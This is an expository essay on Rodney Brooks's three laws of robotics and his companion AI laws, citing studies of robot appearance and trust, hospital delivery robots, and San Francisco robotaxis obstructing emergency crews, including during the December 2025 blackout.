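# Rodney Brooks's Three Laws of Robotics

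## What the three laws say and where they come from

Rodney Brooks's three laws of robotics are rules of thumb about why robots succeed or fail as products. Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He published the laws on his blog in July 2024, under the title *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, and drew them from almost five decades in the field. In plain words:

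1. People judge from a robot's looks what it can do and how clever it is. The robot has to match that impression or "slightly over deliver" on it, or people will not accept it.
2. Robots that share a space with people must not take away those people's agency, meaning their ability to do what they need to do there. This matters most while a robot is failing, as every robot sometimes will.
3. After a technique first performs a task in the laboratory, it needs ten or more years of steady improvement before it is cheap and its makers know its limits well enough for it to work 99.9% of the time. Each further nine of reliability (99.99%, then 99.999%) takes another ten years.

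Brooks's laws are generalisations from his own career, not laws in the physicist's sense. He gives examples but no data set or derivation, so any of the laws could be wrong. In a shorter version on his company's blog, *3 Laws of Robotics*, he calls them "implicit" laws that had guided him before he wrote them down.

### The laboratory and the customer

All three laws depend on the difference between a laboratory demonstration and a deployment. A laboratory demonstration shows, live or on video, that a technique can work. Brooks pictures a "phalanx of graduate students" who have worked hard on an idea and will do everything they can to help the robot succeed. This is not dishonest, since they set out to show only that the idea is plausible. But video makes the result harder to judge, because a viewer cannot tell how many takes the makers needed, whether they sped up the film, or whether a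 person off camera was controlling the robot (teleoperation). One clip also does not show whether the method would work with a different object or in a different room.

Deployment means that paying customers use the robot without its designers present. Nobody is standing by to rescue the robot if a task that has worked many times before fails on, in Brooks's example, the 8,354th attempt. The customer also has to want to buy again. If the robot makes life worse for the people around it, that customer will stop buying, and others may too. Most robots need an emergency stop button, but Brooks thinks the people who built and sold the robot have failed if a customer ever feels the need to press it.

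Some arrangements fall between the two. For example, a firm may pay for a trial in which the maker's engineers stand beside the robot all day. Under the definition above, this is not yet a deployment, even though the firm is paying.

### Who is speaking, and what he sells

Brooks earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981 and joined the MIT faculty in 1984. According to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, his official biography, he directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and then its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, from 1997 to 2007. He also started companies. iRobot, which he co-founded in 1990, made the Roomba and the PackBot, a tracked robot for soldiers. Rethink Robotics, which ran from 2008 to 2018, sold factories the robots Baxter and Sawyer, which worked alongside people. In 2019 he co-founded Robust.AI, where he is now chief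 technology officer. It makes Carter, a self-driving cart for warehouses.

The laws draw on long experience, but mostly with robots that clean floors. Brooks says the companies he founded have sold more than 50 million robots. Nearly all of them were Roombas, and the count includes robots that iRobot sold after he left its board in 2011. Rethink sold thousands of Baxters and Sawyers. Robust.AI had deployed a little over 100 Carters by August 2026, according to the company's release *Robust.AI Appoints Marin Tchakarov CEO as Orders for Carter Mobile Robot Soar* (2026).

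He also has money at stake. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks recounts pitching his company to venture capitalists who asked why anyone would bother with wheeled machines. They told him everyone knew that humanoid robots would take over most human jobs in two years. (A humanoid robot has a roughly human form, usually a head, torso and two arms, on legs or wheels.) Robust.AI competes with humanoid makers for investment, so investors whom Brooks talks out of humanoids might back Carter instead.

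The laws also fit Carter rather well. It looks like a utility cart, so nobody expects it to climb stairs. *Helping robots fit into the human workplace* (Winn, 2026) reports that workers can cut it off, push or pull it in any direction with one hand, and direct it with gestures. The company's terminology also works in its favor. An article on its website, *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*, distinguishes robots "produced" and "shipped" from robots "deployed", and rates a hundred deployed, about the number Robust.AI had in the field that summer, above claims of thousands produced.

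None of this makes the laws false. Someone who believed them would build something like Carter, and Brooks came to doubt humanoids after decades of making them. His MIT group began work on a humanoid called Cog in 1992 and developed seven humanoid platforms, and he also counts Baxter and Sawyer as humanoids. His September 2025 essay caused what Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* describes as a furor among roboticists, partly because his own ideas had informed the humanoid craze. Still, his claims about his rivals' machines need support from people who do not sell wheeled robots.

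### Laws for builders and buyers

Brooks named his laws in honour of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Asimov's three laws are commands that fictional engineers build into fictional robots. Singer (2009) lists them in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*: a robot must not harm people or, through inaction, let them come to harm; it must obey people, unless that would break the first law; and it must preserve itself, unless that would break either of the other two. Asimov's plots come from robots that follow these laws and still go wrong. Singer also quotes Brooks on why the robots made by iRobot, a company named after one of Asimov's books, did not obey the laws: "I can't build Asimov's laws in them."

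Brooks wrote his laws for people who design and sell robots, and they are just as useful to someone deciding whether to buy one. A robot does not need to understand the laws or have software that represents them. They are not chiefly ethical rules, since the consequence of breaking one is losing a customer. They are more like Clarke's three laws, which are also generalisations about technology. The best known of Clarke's laws is that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic.

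Each of Brooks's laws combines an observation about the world, design advice, and a prediction of what happens to builders who ignore that advice. Some of this is in the laws themselves and some is in the explanations that follow them.

| Law | Observation | Advice | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | People infer a robot's abilities from its looks | Do not make a robot look more capable than it is | Disappointed customers will not buy again or recommend it |
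| Agency | Robots fail at times, and then get in people's way | Let people carry on with what they need to do, above all during a failure | The robots "will end up undeployed" |
| Ten years | New techniques rarely reach a deployed robot within ten years of a laboratory demonstration | Learn a technique's limits, and build in defences against its failures | Users will doubt that the robot makes their lives better |

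The claims in the three laws need different kinds of evidence. Psychologists can test whether people infer a robot's ability from its looks by showing people different robots and asking what they think each can do. Researchers can use incident records to count how often robots obstruct nurses or firefighters. They can measure the ten-year lag from historical records, provided they date demonstrations and products consistently. Testing the advice would require comparing robots that follow it with similar robots that do not.

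The predictions are about markets, and they can fail even if the observation is right. Buyers might overrate a human-shaped robot, discover its limits, and keep it anyway because it is cheap or does one chore well. Brooks concedes that an impressive exterior may bring in funding, and a young company can operate on funding for years before it needs repeat customers.

The agency law has a further gap. When a robot breaks the appearance or reliability law, the person let down is usually a customer, who can refuse to buy another. But a nurse stuck behind a delivery robot did not buy it, and a firefighter facing a stalled driverless car is not its passenger. Somebody else, such as a hospital manager or a regulator, has to act for those robots to disappear.

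Brooks's ten-year law is that technologies "need 10+ years", so one good counterexample would refute it as worded. But in his explanation he writes only that he has "rarely seen" a younger technique in a deployed robot, which allows for exceptions.

### Deployment realism

The attitude behind all this can be called deployment realism, the view that a demonstration is a poor guide to when a technology will work for customers at scale. Brooks gave this view its most general form in August 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. New research ideas, he writes, take 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. Publicity moves much faster. In mid-2025 he saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, and a year later almost every AI advertisement he saw there was about them. Software typically takes 20 years or more to be adopted at scale,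 and hardware takes longer. Reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years of use at scale.

His software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Work on Linux, a free version, started in 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. *Deployment at scale takes decades*, from April 2025, gives an example from Brooks's own research, a contribution he made 40 years earlier to a field now central to drones and mobile robots. It took 30 years to start becoming practical. Brooks thinks people make bad forecasts when they see a laboratory technique improve every six months and expect businesses to change at the same speed.

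This claim is about timing and does not rule out humanoid robots that work. At the end of his September 2025 essay, Brooks forecasts plenty of humanoids within fifteen years, though on wheels, with one to three arms and often simple two-fingered grippers for hands. The time limit is easy to lose in retelling. In the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, Brooks dismisses Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants as "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks had called it fantasy to believe that humanoids would do people's manual work just as well and more cheaply "any time within decades".

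"Decades" is a strong claim, and the three laws alone do not support it. In the same essay, Brooks applies his ten-year rule and concludes only that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity (skill in handling varied objects with hands) is more than ten years away. To get from ten years to decades, he relies on a technical argument. Companies are training humanoids largely on video of people's hands, which leaves out touch, and he does not believe the robots can learn to be dexterous without it. If the training worked but the product still took fifteen years to arrive, that argument would be wrong and deployment realism would still hold.

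Deployment realism is easiest to challenge where it relies on precedent. A reader of the August 2026 essay asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, especially now that generative AI exists. Brooks replied that there was no reason to assume so, and that thinking "this time is different" was an old mistake. That is a fair starting point, but it does not answer someone who has a specific reason to expect a shorter wait, and Brooks has given a few such reasons himself.

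In a talk on 17 September 2025, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks called the present a "golden age" for robot deployments. Smartphones have turned cameras and motion sensors into commodities, and electric scooters have done the same for motors and batteries. Smart appliances have done the same for $3 processors that outperform the main computers of robots from fifteen years ago. Robots can now carry enough computing power to build maps from camera images, an ability he thought had fully matured only in the previous three years.

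The same slides include the line "Nirvana is not actually imminent". Brooks divided robot abilities into those ready for products, such as steering around moving obstacles and tracking people's movements, and those still "coming along". The second group included adult-sized two-legged robots that are safe to be near, and dexterity at 10% of human capability. He charged that humanoid companies had not delivered some of the things a human shape is supposed to make possible and were "punting" on others. He also listed the waves of hype he had lived through. "Humanoid Robots I" runs from 1992, when his group started on Cog, to 2018, when Rethink closed. "Humanoid Robots II" begins in 2024.

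### The companion laws of AI

Brooks published three parallel laws about AI systems, *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, together with the robotics laws; both posts carry the date 29 July 2024 in RSS Parrot's *Blog*, an automatic record of his site. He had already presented the AI laws that year in a keynote to a conference of chief information officers at MIT, as Wladawsky-Berger (2024) recounts. They are:

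1. People who see an AI system perform one task immediately estimate its competence at related tasks, and they usually put it far too high.
2. Most successful AI deployments have a person somewhere in the loop, perhaps the user, whose intelligence makes up for the system's rough edges.
3. Unless its makers carefully restrict where an AI system operates, it will keep meeting rare special cases that take decades to find and fix.

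Brooks illustrated overestimation with large language models, which he wrote "cannot reason at all". The mathematics those models have done since then shows that he underestimated them. The AI law about overestimation is closely related to the robotics law about appearance. Brooks compared the two in May 2025 in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, writing that human language lures people in to generative AI and human appearance lures them in to humanoid robots.

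## The first law: a robot's appearance is a promise

In his first law, Brooks argues that people infer what a robot can do from its appearance. If it looks more capable than it is, customers are disappointed and do not buy again or recommend it to others.

The Roomba is his example of getting this right. Brooks explains that its disk shape lets it turn in place without bumping into anything new, and that it is low enough to clean under the overhang of kitchen cabinets. Besides serving these engineering purposes, the shape helps an owner guess the robot's limits. The Roomba can't climb a step or wash a window, and its flat body doesn't look as if it could. The handle suggests that a person can pick it up, which owners have to do when it gets stuck.

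PackBot has tracks like a small tank's, so people expect it to cope with stairs and rough ground. In 2011, after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, operators drove PackBots by remote control up staircases covered in rubble. They also used the robots to open doors and point cameras at pressure and temperature gauges in highly radioactive parts of the reactor buildings.

Both robots are successes from Brooks's own company, and he chose them after they had succeeded, so they illustrate the law but don't test it. An appearance that matches a robot's abilities also doesn't guarantee lasting success. Chinese vacuums with laser sensors eventually supplanted the Roomba, according to Fernholz's December 2025 New York Times profile, *He’s the Godfather of Modern Robotics*.

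The first law is hard for humanoids to satisfy. Brooks told Fernholz that people who see the humanoid form "think it's going to be able to do everything a human can". To match or slightly exceed that impression, a robot would need to be at least as capable as a person.

### The uncanny valley and false advertising

The law is easy to confuse with the uncanny valley, which the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. According to *A Review on Human Comfort Factors, Measurements, and Improvements in Human–Robot Collaboration*, people warm to robots that look more human, up to a point where the response turns sharply to revulsion. The response becomes positive again when the likeness is closer still. Mori's idea is about whether a robot's appearance makes people uneasy, and Brooks's law is about what that appearance leads them to think the robot can do. A faceless metal humanoid might unsettle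 nobody and still lead people to think it can cook dinner, while a lifelike talking head on a reception desk might be creepy but do everything its appearance suggests.

The two may share a cause, though. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes expectation violation theory, one explanation of the uncanny valley. According to this theory, human-looking robots seem eerie because people expect them to behave like humans and then see them move mechanically.

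Breaking the law also differs from false advertising, because a robot's shape contains no explicit claim that a buyer can quote back. A company could print its robot's exact limits on the box and still disappoint customers who had judged the robot by its appearance. Warnings do seem to help, though. In a study described in UC Santa Cruz's *robotic etiquette*, the computer scientist Laurel Riek asked people to hang a large banner together with a mobile robot that sometimes dropped its end by design. Those who knew beforehand that it might malfunction recovered from the errors more quickly.

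### Do people infer ability from form?

A robot's appearance does shape what people expect of it, but a human shape has a smaller effect than Brooks implies. In *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments*, Dennler and colleagues (2022) showed Americans pictures of 165 social robots. The researchers sorted the robots by what people likened them to: 46 resembled humans, 28 animals, and 91 machines or other objects. One group of 805 people rated how well the robots could perceive their surroundings, move about and handle things, and another group rated their competence. The scale had seven points, with the neutral midpoint shown as zero in the table. The last column gives η², the share of the variation in ratings associated with the difference between human-like and mechanical robots.

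| Expected ability | Human-like robots | Mechanical robots | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving and interpreting | 0.95 | 0.26 | 4.6% |
| Moving and handling objects | −0.22 | −0.58 | 1.3% |
| Competence | 0.86 | 0.90 | no significant difference |

On average, people slightly doubted that even the human-like robots could get around and handle objects, so they were far from expecting them to do everything a person can. But they were judging photographs of robots built for social interaction, many about 25 centimetres tall. A video of a full-sized humanoid folding laundry could well make a stronger impression, as height was the feature that most often predicted what people expected.

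Expectations also vary among human forms. Robots that people likened to a baby scored −0.45 on perception, against 1.23 for those they likened to "a person" (η² = 21%). A designer who wants a human shape can therefore lower expectations by making it childlike. Dennler and colleagues also found that expectations about one ability extend to others. People expected better perception from robots that looked better at moving, with a correlation above 0.63.

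*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) surveys earlier work and reports that people tend to attribute more mental capacities to robots that look more human, though these attributions may not rise steadily with human likeness. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that exposure to fictional robots also raises what people expect of real ones. They adopt Brooks's term for the problem, a violation of the "appearance promise".

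### What happens when a robot falls short

A clean test of the law's second step would give two robots the same abilities and different looks, then let both fail. *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine* comes fairly close. Participants followed the gaze of either a human-like or a robot-like agent and rated how much of a mind it had. Over time, the ratings fell for the human-like agent and rose slightly for the robot-like one, regardless of how reliable the agent was. The researchers had not expected this. They suggest that stiff eye movements undermined the human-like agent's first impression, while any social behavior from the robot-like one pleasantly surprised participants. This explanation fits Brooks's advice to over-deliver slightly, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results.

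Most other experiments change people's expectations by telling or showing them something. *Judging a bot by its cover* (2010) set high or low expectations for personal robots. According to Pagliarani and colleagues' summary, setting low expectations led to less disappointment and kinder judgements than overselling the robots did.

Horstmann and Krämer (2020), in *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot*, told 162 people, nearly all students, that a small humanoid called Nao was a skilled conversationalist. An experimenter in the next room secretly controlled it. Nao talked fluently with half the participants, but misheard answers and made grammatical mistakes with the rest. Ratings of its competence averaged 4.03 out of 5 in the fluent group and 3.38 in the other. The experimenters had also described Nao as either a future assistant or a future competitor to humans. Nao's skill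 had a standardised effect of 0.41 on how people judged the whole interaction. Its expected role had an effect of 0.15, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

Horstmann and Krämer conclude that behavior matters more than expectations. But their results are limited as a test of Brooks's law. Everyone heard the same praise of Nao's skills, so the experiment cannot show whether people who expected a clumsy robot would have minded the mistakes less.

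In two online studies with 600 people in total, Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues varied how well participants expected a robot to perform (*Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, 2025). Participants first watched a robot work in a restaurant, either flawlessly or badly, and then saw it fail at a new task. Explaining the failure improved people's opinion of Furhat, a stationary robot with a projected human-like face, most of all among those who already expected little. It made almost no difference for Pepper, a humanoid with arms and a wheeled base.

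Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) also used Pepper in a brain study, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, published in *Science Robotics*. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each talked face to face with Pepper while an operator secretly ran it from a script. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of the men, while the others heard the same words from a motionless robot. After two conversations without errors, Pepper began to interrupt, stray off topic and defend illogical choices. The researchers measured activity at the front of the brain and the hormone oxytocin, asked the men how much they trusted the robot, and counted how often they changed a decision to match its advice.

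The errors cut Pepper's influence on decisions by more than half, and trust dropped sharply for both versions. When the expressive robot made errors, brain regions that people use to reason about other minds became more active. Higher oxytocin also correlated with lower trust, most strongly in that condition. Topoglu and colleagues conclude that expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust".

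That conclusion is stronger than some of the evidence. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), who include the study's lead author, write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, an article for a general audience, that errors damaged the robot's influence and people's trust in it whether or not it was expressive. Expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to those errors. The proposed chain from brain activity through oxytocin and trust to decisions came from exploratory analyses, and the team's further checks gave it only limited support. Both groups also saw the same robot body, so the study did not test the effect of a human shape. It is good evidence that mistakes reduce trust in a robot, and weaker evidence that a human manner makes that loss greater.

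### From disappointment to lost sales

The last step of the argument is about buying, and the closest experiments used chatbots. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues ran four experiments and analysed 461,689 customer sessions with a telecommunications company's chatbot. Giving a chatbot human features lowered satisfaction and intentions to buy among customers who arrived angry, but not among others. *When humanlike chatbots miss the mark in customer service interactions* (2021) reports that when the chatbot solved the problem, it made no difference whether it seemed human. In an experiment with 192 people, inflated expectations accounted for the drop in purchase intentions, and in another the harm shrank when customers learned beforehand not to expect much.

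So Brooks's mechanism exists, at least for software, but it works only when the product fails and the customer is annoyed. Purchase intentions also may not match actual purchases. People sometimes obey a robot they no longer trust. Pagliarani and colleagues describe participants who obeyed irreversible or privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot even while rating it less trustworthy.

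A robot's first impression may matter less over months of ownership. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) argues that people's expectations come to match what a robot repeatedly does. According to Pagliarani and colleagues, it is largely untested whether the expressive faces and soft surfaces of today's home robots will survive their first year with customers.

### Selling the human shape

In his May 2025 essay on generative AI and humanoids, Brooks applies the law to people who have not bought a robot. He compares a fluent language model to a fast talker who convinces people that there is more to him than there is. People conclude that the model could do any white-collar job, since those jobs need people who are good with language. Those who see a humanoid similarly conclude that it could do any manual job. They also believe that AI can learn anything from data, so they assume the robot will eventually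 become as capable as it looks.

This use of the law differs from the original, in which a customer finds out what the robot cannot do and stops buying. An investor who expects the missing abilities to arrive later won't be disappointed for years, if at all. Fernholz reports that Figure AI, a humanoid maker, had raised almost $2 billion since 2022, and that Elon Musk expects Tesla's Optimus to be an excellent surgeon. Figure's funding suggests that a human form impresses investors, but a large possible market would attract them too.

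The law applies to the home robot from 1X Technologies of Palo Alto. Fernholz wrote in December 2025 that buyers could pay $20,000 to have one in their house the following year. Its autonomy was limited, so 1X employees would control it remotely for tasks it couldn't do alone, while teaching it new ones. A customer who only wants the laundry folded may not care whether a person is controlling the robot, but one who assumed from its humanlike appearance that it could do the job alone has misjudged it.

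### Safety at close quarters

A human shape also suggests that a robot is safe to stand next to. In his September 2025 essay, Brooks reasons that humanoid makers want their robots to work in spaces built for people, so people will expect to share those spaces with the robots. In home care, someone might lean on the robot or need its help to wash and get out of bed.

He thinks full-sized walking humanoids cannot yet meet that expectation. Human tendons store energy and release it at the next step, but today's humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors that add energy whenever the robot becomes unstable. If the robot still falls, its legs can swing fast and hit whatever is in the way.

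Small humanoids give a misleading impression of how dangerous a larger one is when it falls. If a robot's height doubles and its proportions and materials stay the same, its width and depth double too, so its mass becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as large. A fall releases energy roughly equal to mass × gravity × the height of the center of mass. Because that height also doubles, the energy becomes 8 × 2 = 16 times as large. A 10-kilogram robot with its center of mass half a meter up releases about 49 joules when it falls. At twice the height, it weighs 80 kilograms and releases about 784 joules.

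Brooks says that a robot twice as tall has eight times the energy, and that the factor could be higher. A leg's strength depends on its cross-sectional area, which only quadruples when height doubles, so a taller robot may need proportionally thicker and heavier legs. But a maker can use lighter materials or padding, and injuries also depend on which part of the robot hits which part of the person.

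Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-sized walking robot (Fernholz gives the distance as three feet). He was once too close to a Digit, the humanoid made by Agility Robotics, when it fell, and has not gone near a walking one since. Someone who evidently works at Agility replied under his essay that work is under way to extend industrial safety standards to humanoids. For now, Digit can work in a cell that separates it from people, as many industrial robots do. The commenter called 24 months a "conservative timeline" for a robot that can safely leave the cell in industrial settings, which would be September 2027, counting from the essay. Brooks answered that all future timelines are conservative until they are not.

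Keeping a humanoid in a cell solves the safety problem but removes part of the reason for its human shape. If nobody can share the space, Brooks argues, a company might as well build a special-purpose machine. Others are less worried. Aaron Prather of the standards organization ASTM International told Fernholz that humanoids are not inherently unsafe but need clear guidelines, and that remotely controlled ones in homes are "new territory". A 1X representative said that new mechanisms make the company's robot "uniquely safe and compliant around people".

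### The case for building humanoids anyway

Humanoid makers argue that stairs, door handles and tools suit human bodies, so one human-shaped machine might replace many specialised ones. Figure adds that a robot built like a person can learn directly from video of people, though Brooks disputes how much dexterity it can learn that way. If these arguments are right, the human form serves a practical purpose, as the Roomba's disk does. PackBot can climb stairs and open doors without looking human, but that does not show that tracks would be the best choice for a kitchen. Brooks's law allows a humanoid that can do what it appears able to do.

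Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, objects to a different part of the case. He told Fernholz that general-purpose robots do not need human-level dexterity to be valuable. A warehouse manager can run a trial and buy the robot based on how many boxes it moves, so its looks hardly matter after the trial. I expect the law to hold better for home robots, because their buyers have less chance to test them first.

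Baxter, a factory robot from Brooks's own company Rethink, had a head, a torso and two arms. Researchers liked it, but it never caught on in industry. Industry observers told Fernholz that the mechanics that made it safe around people also made it imprecise. Brooks argues that the design was too different from what robot buyers were used to. If the observers are right, Baxter may have broken the first law, because a robot with two arms looks as if it can do precise work. In Brooks's explanation, its appearance put buyers off without promising too much, which is a problem the law does not cover.

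### Overestimating AI

The first companion law of AI applies the same idea to performance instead of looks: people who see an AI system do one task usually overestimate how well it can do related ones. The main example in 2024 was reasoning. Brooks wrote that language models do not reason "by any reasonable definition of reason". He rejected the reply that they reason in a different way, because he thought it led people to badly wrong predictions about how well the technology would work.

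It is fair to test Brooks by his predictions, and this one was wrong. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so text that only sounded like a proof would have failed. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

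The models of 2024 were much weaker, and Brooks might have been closer to the truth if he had written only about them. But he wrote about language models in general, and in May 2025 he still said they could only predict likely next words. Claude helped to prove the theorem, though it may well reason differently from a human mathematician.

The part of the law about how people generalise holds up better. It is natural to assume that an AI system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis could also plan a trip or follow a recipe, because a person who could prove it almost certainly could. The system may not be able to, so each ability needs its own test. In a physical example from Pagliarani and colleagues, someone who has seen a robot grasp objects reliably may assume that it will also hand them over safely.

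The claim that people usually guess far too high is harder to defend. Brooks gives examples of overestimates but does not count whether they outnumber underestimates, and his own guess about reasoning was far too low. Underestimates may also be harder to notice. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that people who expect little of a robot interact with it less, so they do not discover what it can do.

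## The second law: robots must not take away people's agency

Brooks's second law protects people's agency, above all while a robot is failing. A practical way to apply it is to ask whether the people nearby can still get past the robot, move it, or tell it what to do. If they can do none of these, they have to wait for someone else to deal with it.

Agency is separate from physical safety. A robot that stops suddenly may injure nobody but still block a fire crew. An emergency stop button can make the obstruction worse by halting a robot that would otherwise have kept moving.

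### Hospital robots

Brooks's first example is a robot that carries dirty sheets and dishes from hospital wards. Hospitals use these robots to reduce nurses' work, but Brooks writes that they often add to it. A robot that does not notice an emergency can block nurses who are pushing a critically ill patient to treatment. Other robots wait for the lift in front of its doors, where people need to get in and out. Brooks does not name a hospital or count such cases.

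Field research supports the milder part of this. Mutlu and Forlizzi observed a delivery robot on an acute internal medicine ward and an obstetrics unit. According to the review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, staff on the acute ward hardly tolerated the robot, which interrupted their daily routine. The two units differed in how useful staff found the robot and how far they accepted it, so a robot's effect on agency depends partly on the workplace. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies of hospital staff and robots and found that most barriers were fundamentally organisational. A hospital might therefore solve some of these problems by changing a robot's routes or schedule.

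Delivery robots can also settle into routine use. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a Chinese hospital where robots took over a substantial part of infusion delivery, which had suffered from staff shortages and mix-ups. The robots follow preprogrammed routes and can serve four departments in one trip. This helps the pharmacy, but a nurse who meets the robot in a corridor might judge it differently.

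### Driverless cars and fire crews

Brooks's other example is driverless cars in San Francisco, where he lives. He describes cars that blocked intersections until a remote operator attended to them, and others that drove into fire scenes and stopped, sometimes on top of the hoses. He writes that firefighters could not move the cars or communicate with them.

The city's records support much of this. In August 2023, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues told state regulators of almost 600 reported incidents since driverless service began (*Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023). The fire department had written about 50 reports of interference that year. Cars had blocked fire station entrances and routes to emergencies, and some had hit or nearly hit crews or their equipment. Mission Local (2023) reported 55 such reports by 8 August, most of them written since May, as the companies expanded.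 In the San Francisco Fire Department's files (2023), one officer commented on a January report that it should be grounds to stop the program.

These counts show that the problem recurred, but not how common it was. The operators did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, so the city suspected it had heard about only a fraction of the stops. Human drivers also get in the way of fire engines, and the city gave no comparable count for them.

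Brooks overstates how helpless the crews were. KALW (2023) reported that police had put one stray car in park and smashed windows to disable others. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had trained more than 900 of the city's police and firefighters and ran a phone line for them. But as Nicholson and colleagues pointed out, eye contact and a wave are much faster than calling a remote adviser. An officer directing traffic cannot safely leave the junction to discuss one car. Jeanine Nicholson, then the fire chief, told the meeting that it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles".

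The problem remained three years later. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), a fire department spokesman describes engines nose to nose with Waymo cars that had detected the siren and stopped. Stopping is safe in a narrow sense, but it leaves the car in the engine's way. Firefighters can scan a code on the car to report the problem, but this works only some of the time.

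### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. This is remote assistance, in which a distant person sends advice or commands to a robot that otherwise runs itself.

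The arrangement worked early in the outage. As the evening went on, more cars reached dark signals, and their requests built up into a backlog. Cars stood still at junctions while they waited for an answer. Fortune (2025) described some that stopped in the middle, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking each other. When that happens, answering one car's request may achieve nothing until the car in front has moved.

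Suppose, for example, that remote staff can clear 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive, each from a different car. The backlog grows by 50 a minute, so after 20 minutes 1,000 cars are waiting. If staff answer in order, the next car to join will wait 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 minutes. Even if new requests then fall to 80 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another 50 minutes to clear. A company with enough staff for ordinary days can therefore still block a city when requests surge.

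Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stoppages with cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

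People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked fire crews on two calls, one of them to the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. There was roughly one long stop for every four signals crossed, although some cars stopped in traffic and not at a signal. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Three instances is a small number, but a delay of 40 minutes is very long for someone waiting for an ambulance.

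Waymo has since apologised. It can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars can cross dark junctions without sending a request. This removes the cause of that queue, but cars can get stuck together for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks show stranded dozens of Waymos in the city's Presidio district, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

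### New rules and the freeway bar

California now requires companies to give emergency crews back some of their agency. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, some of them phased in over the following months, under which companies must:

- respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds;
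- direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order;
- give first responders access to a manual override.

Crews can therefore tell a car what to do, or move it themselves. An ordinary driver stuck behind the same car gains neither power.

The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, also lost patience. In July 2026, its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* quotes the agency's head as writing that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme" cases. Every city sees them daily, so companies can less easily excuse failures there than failures in freak conditions.

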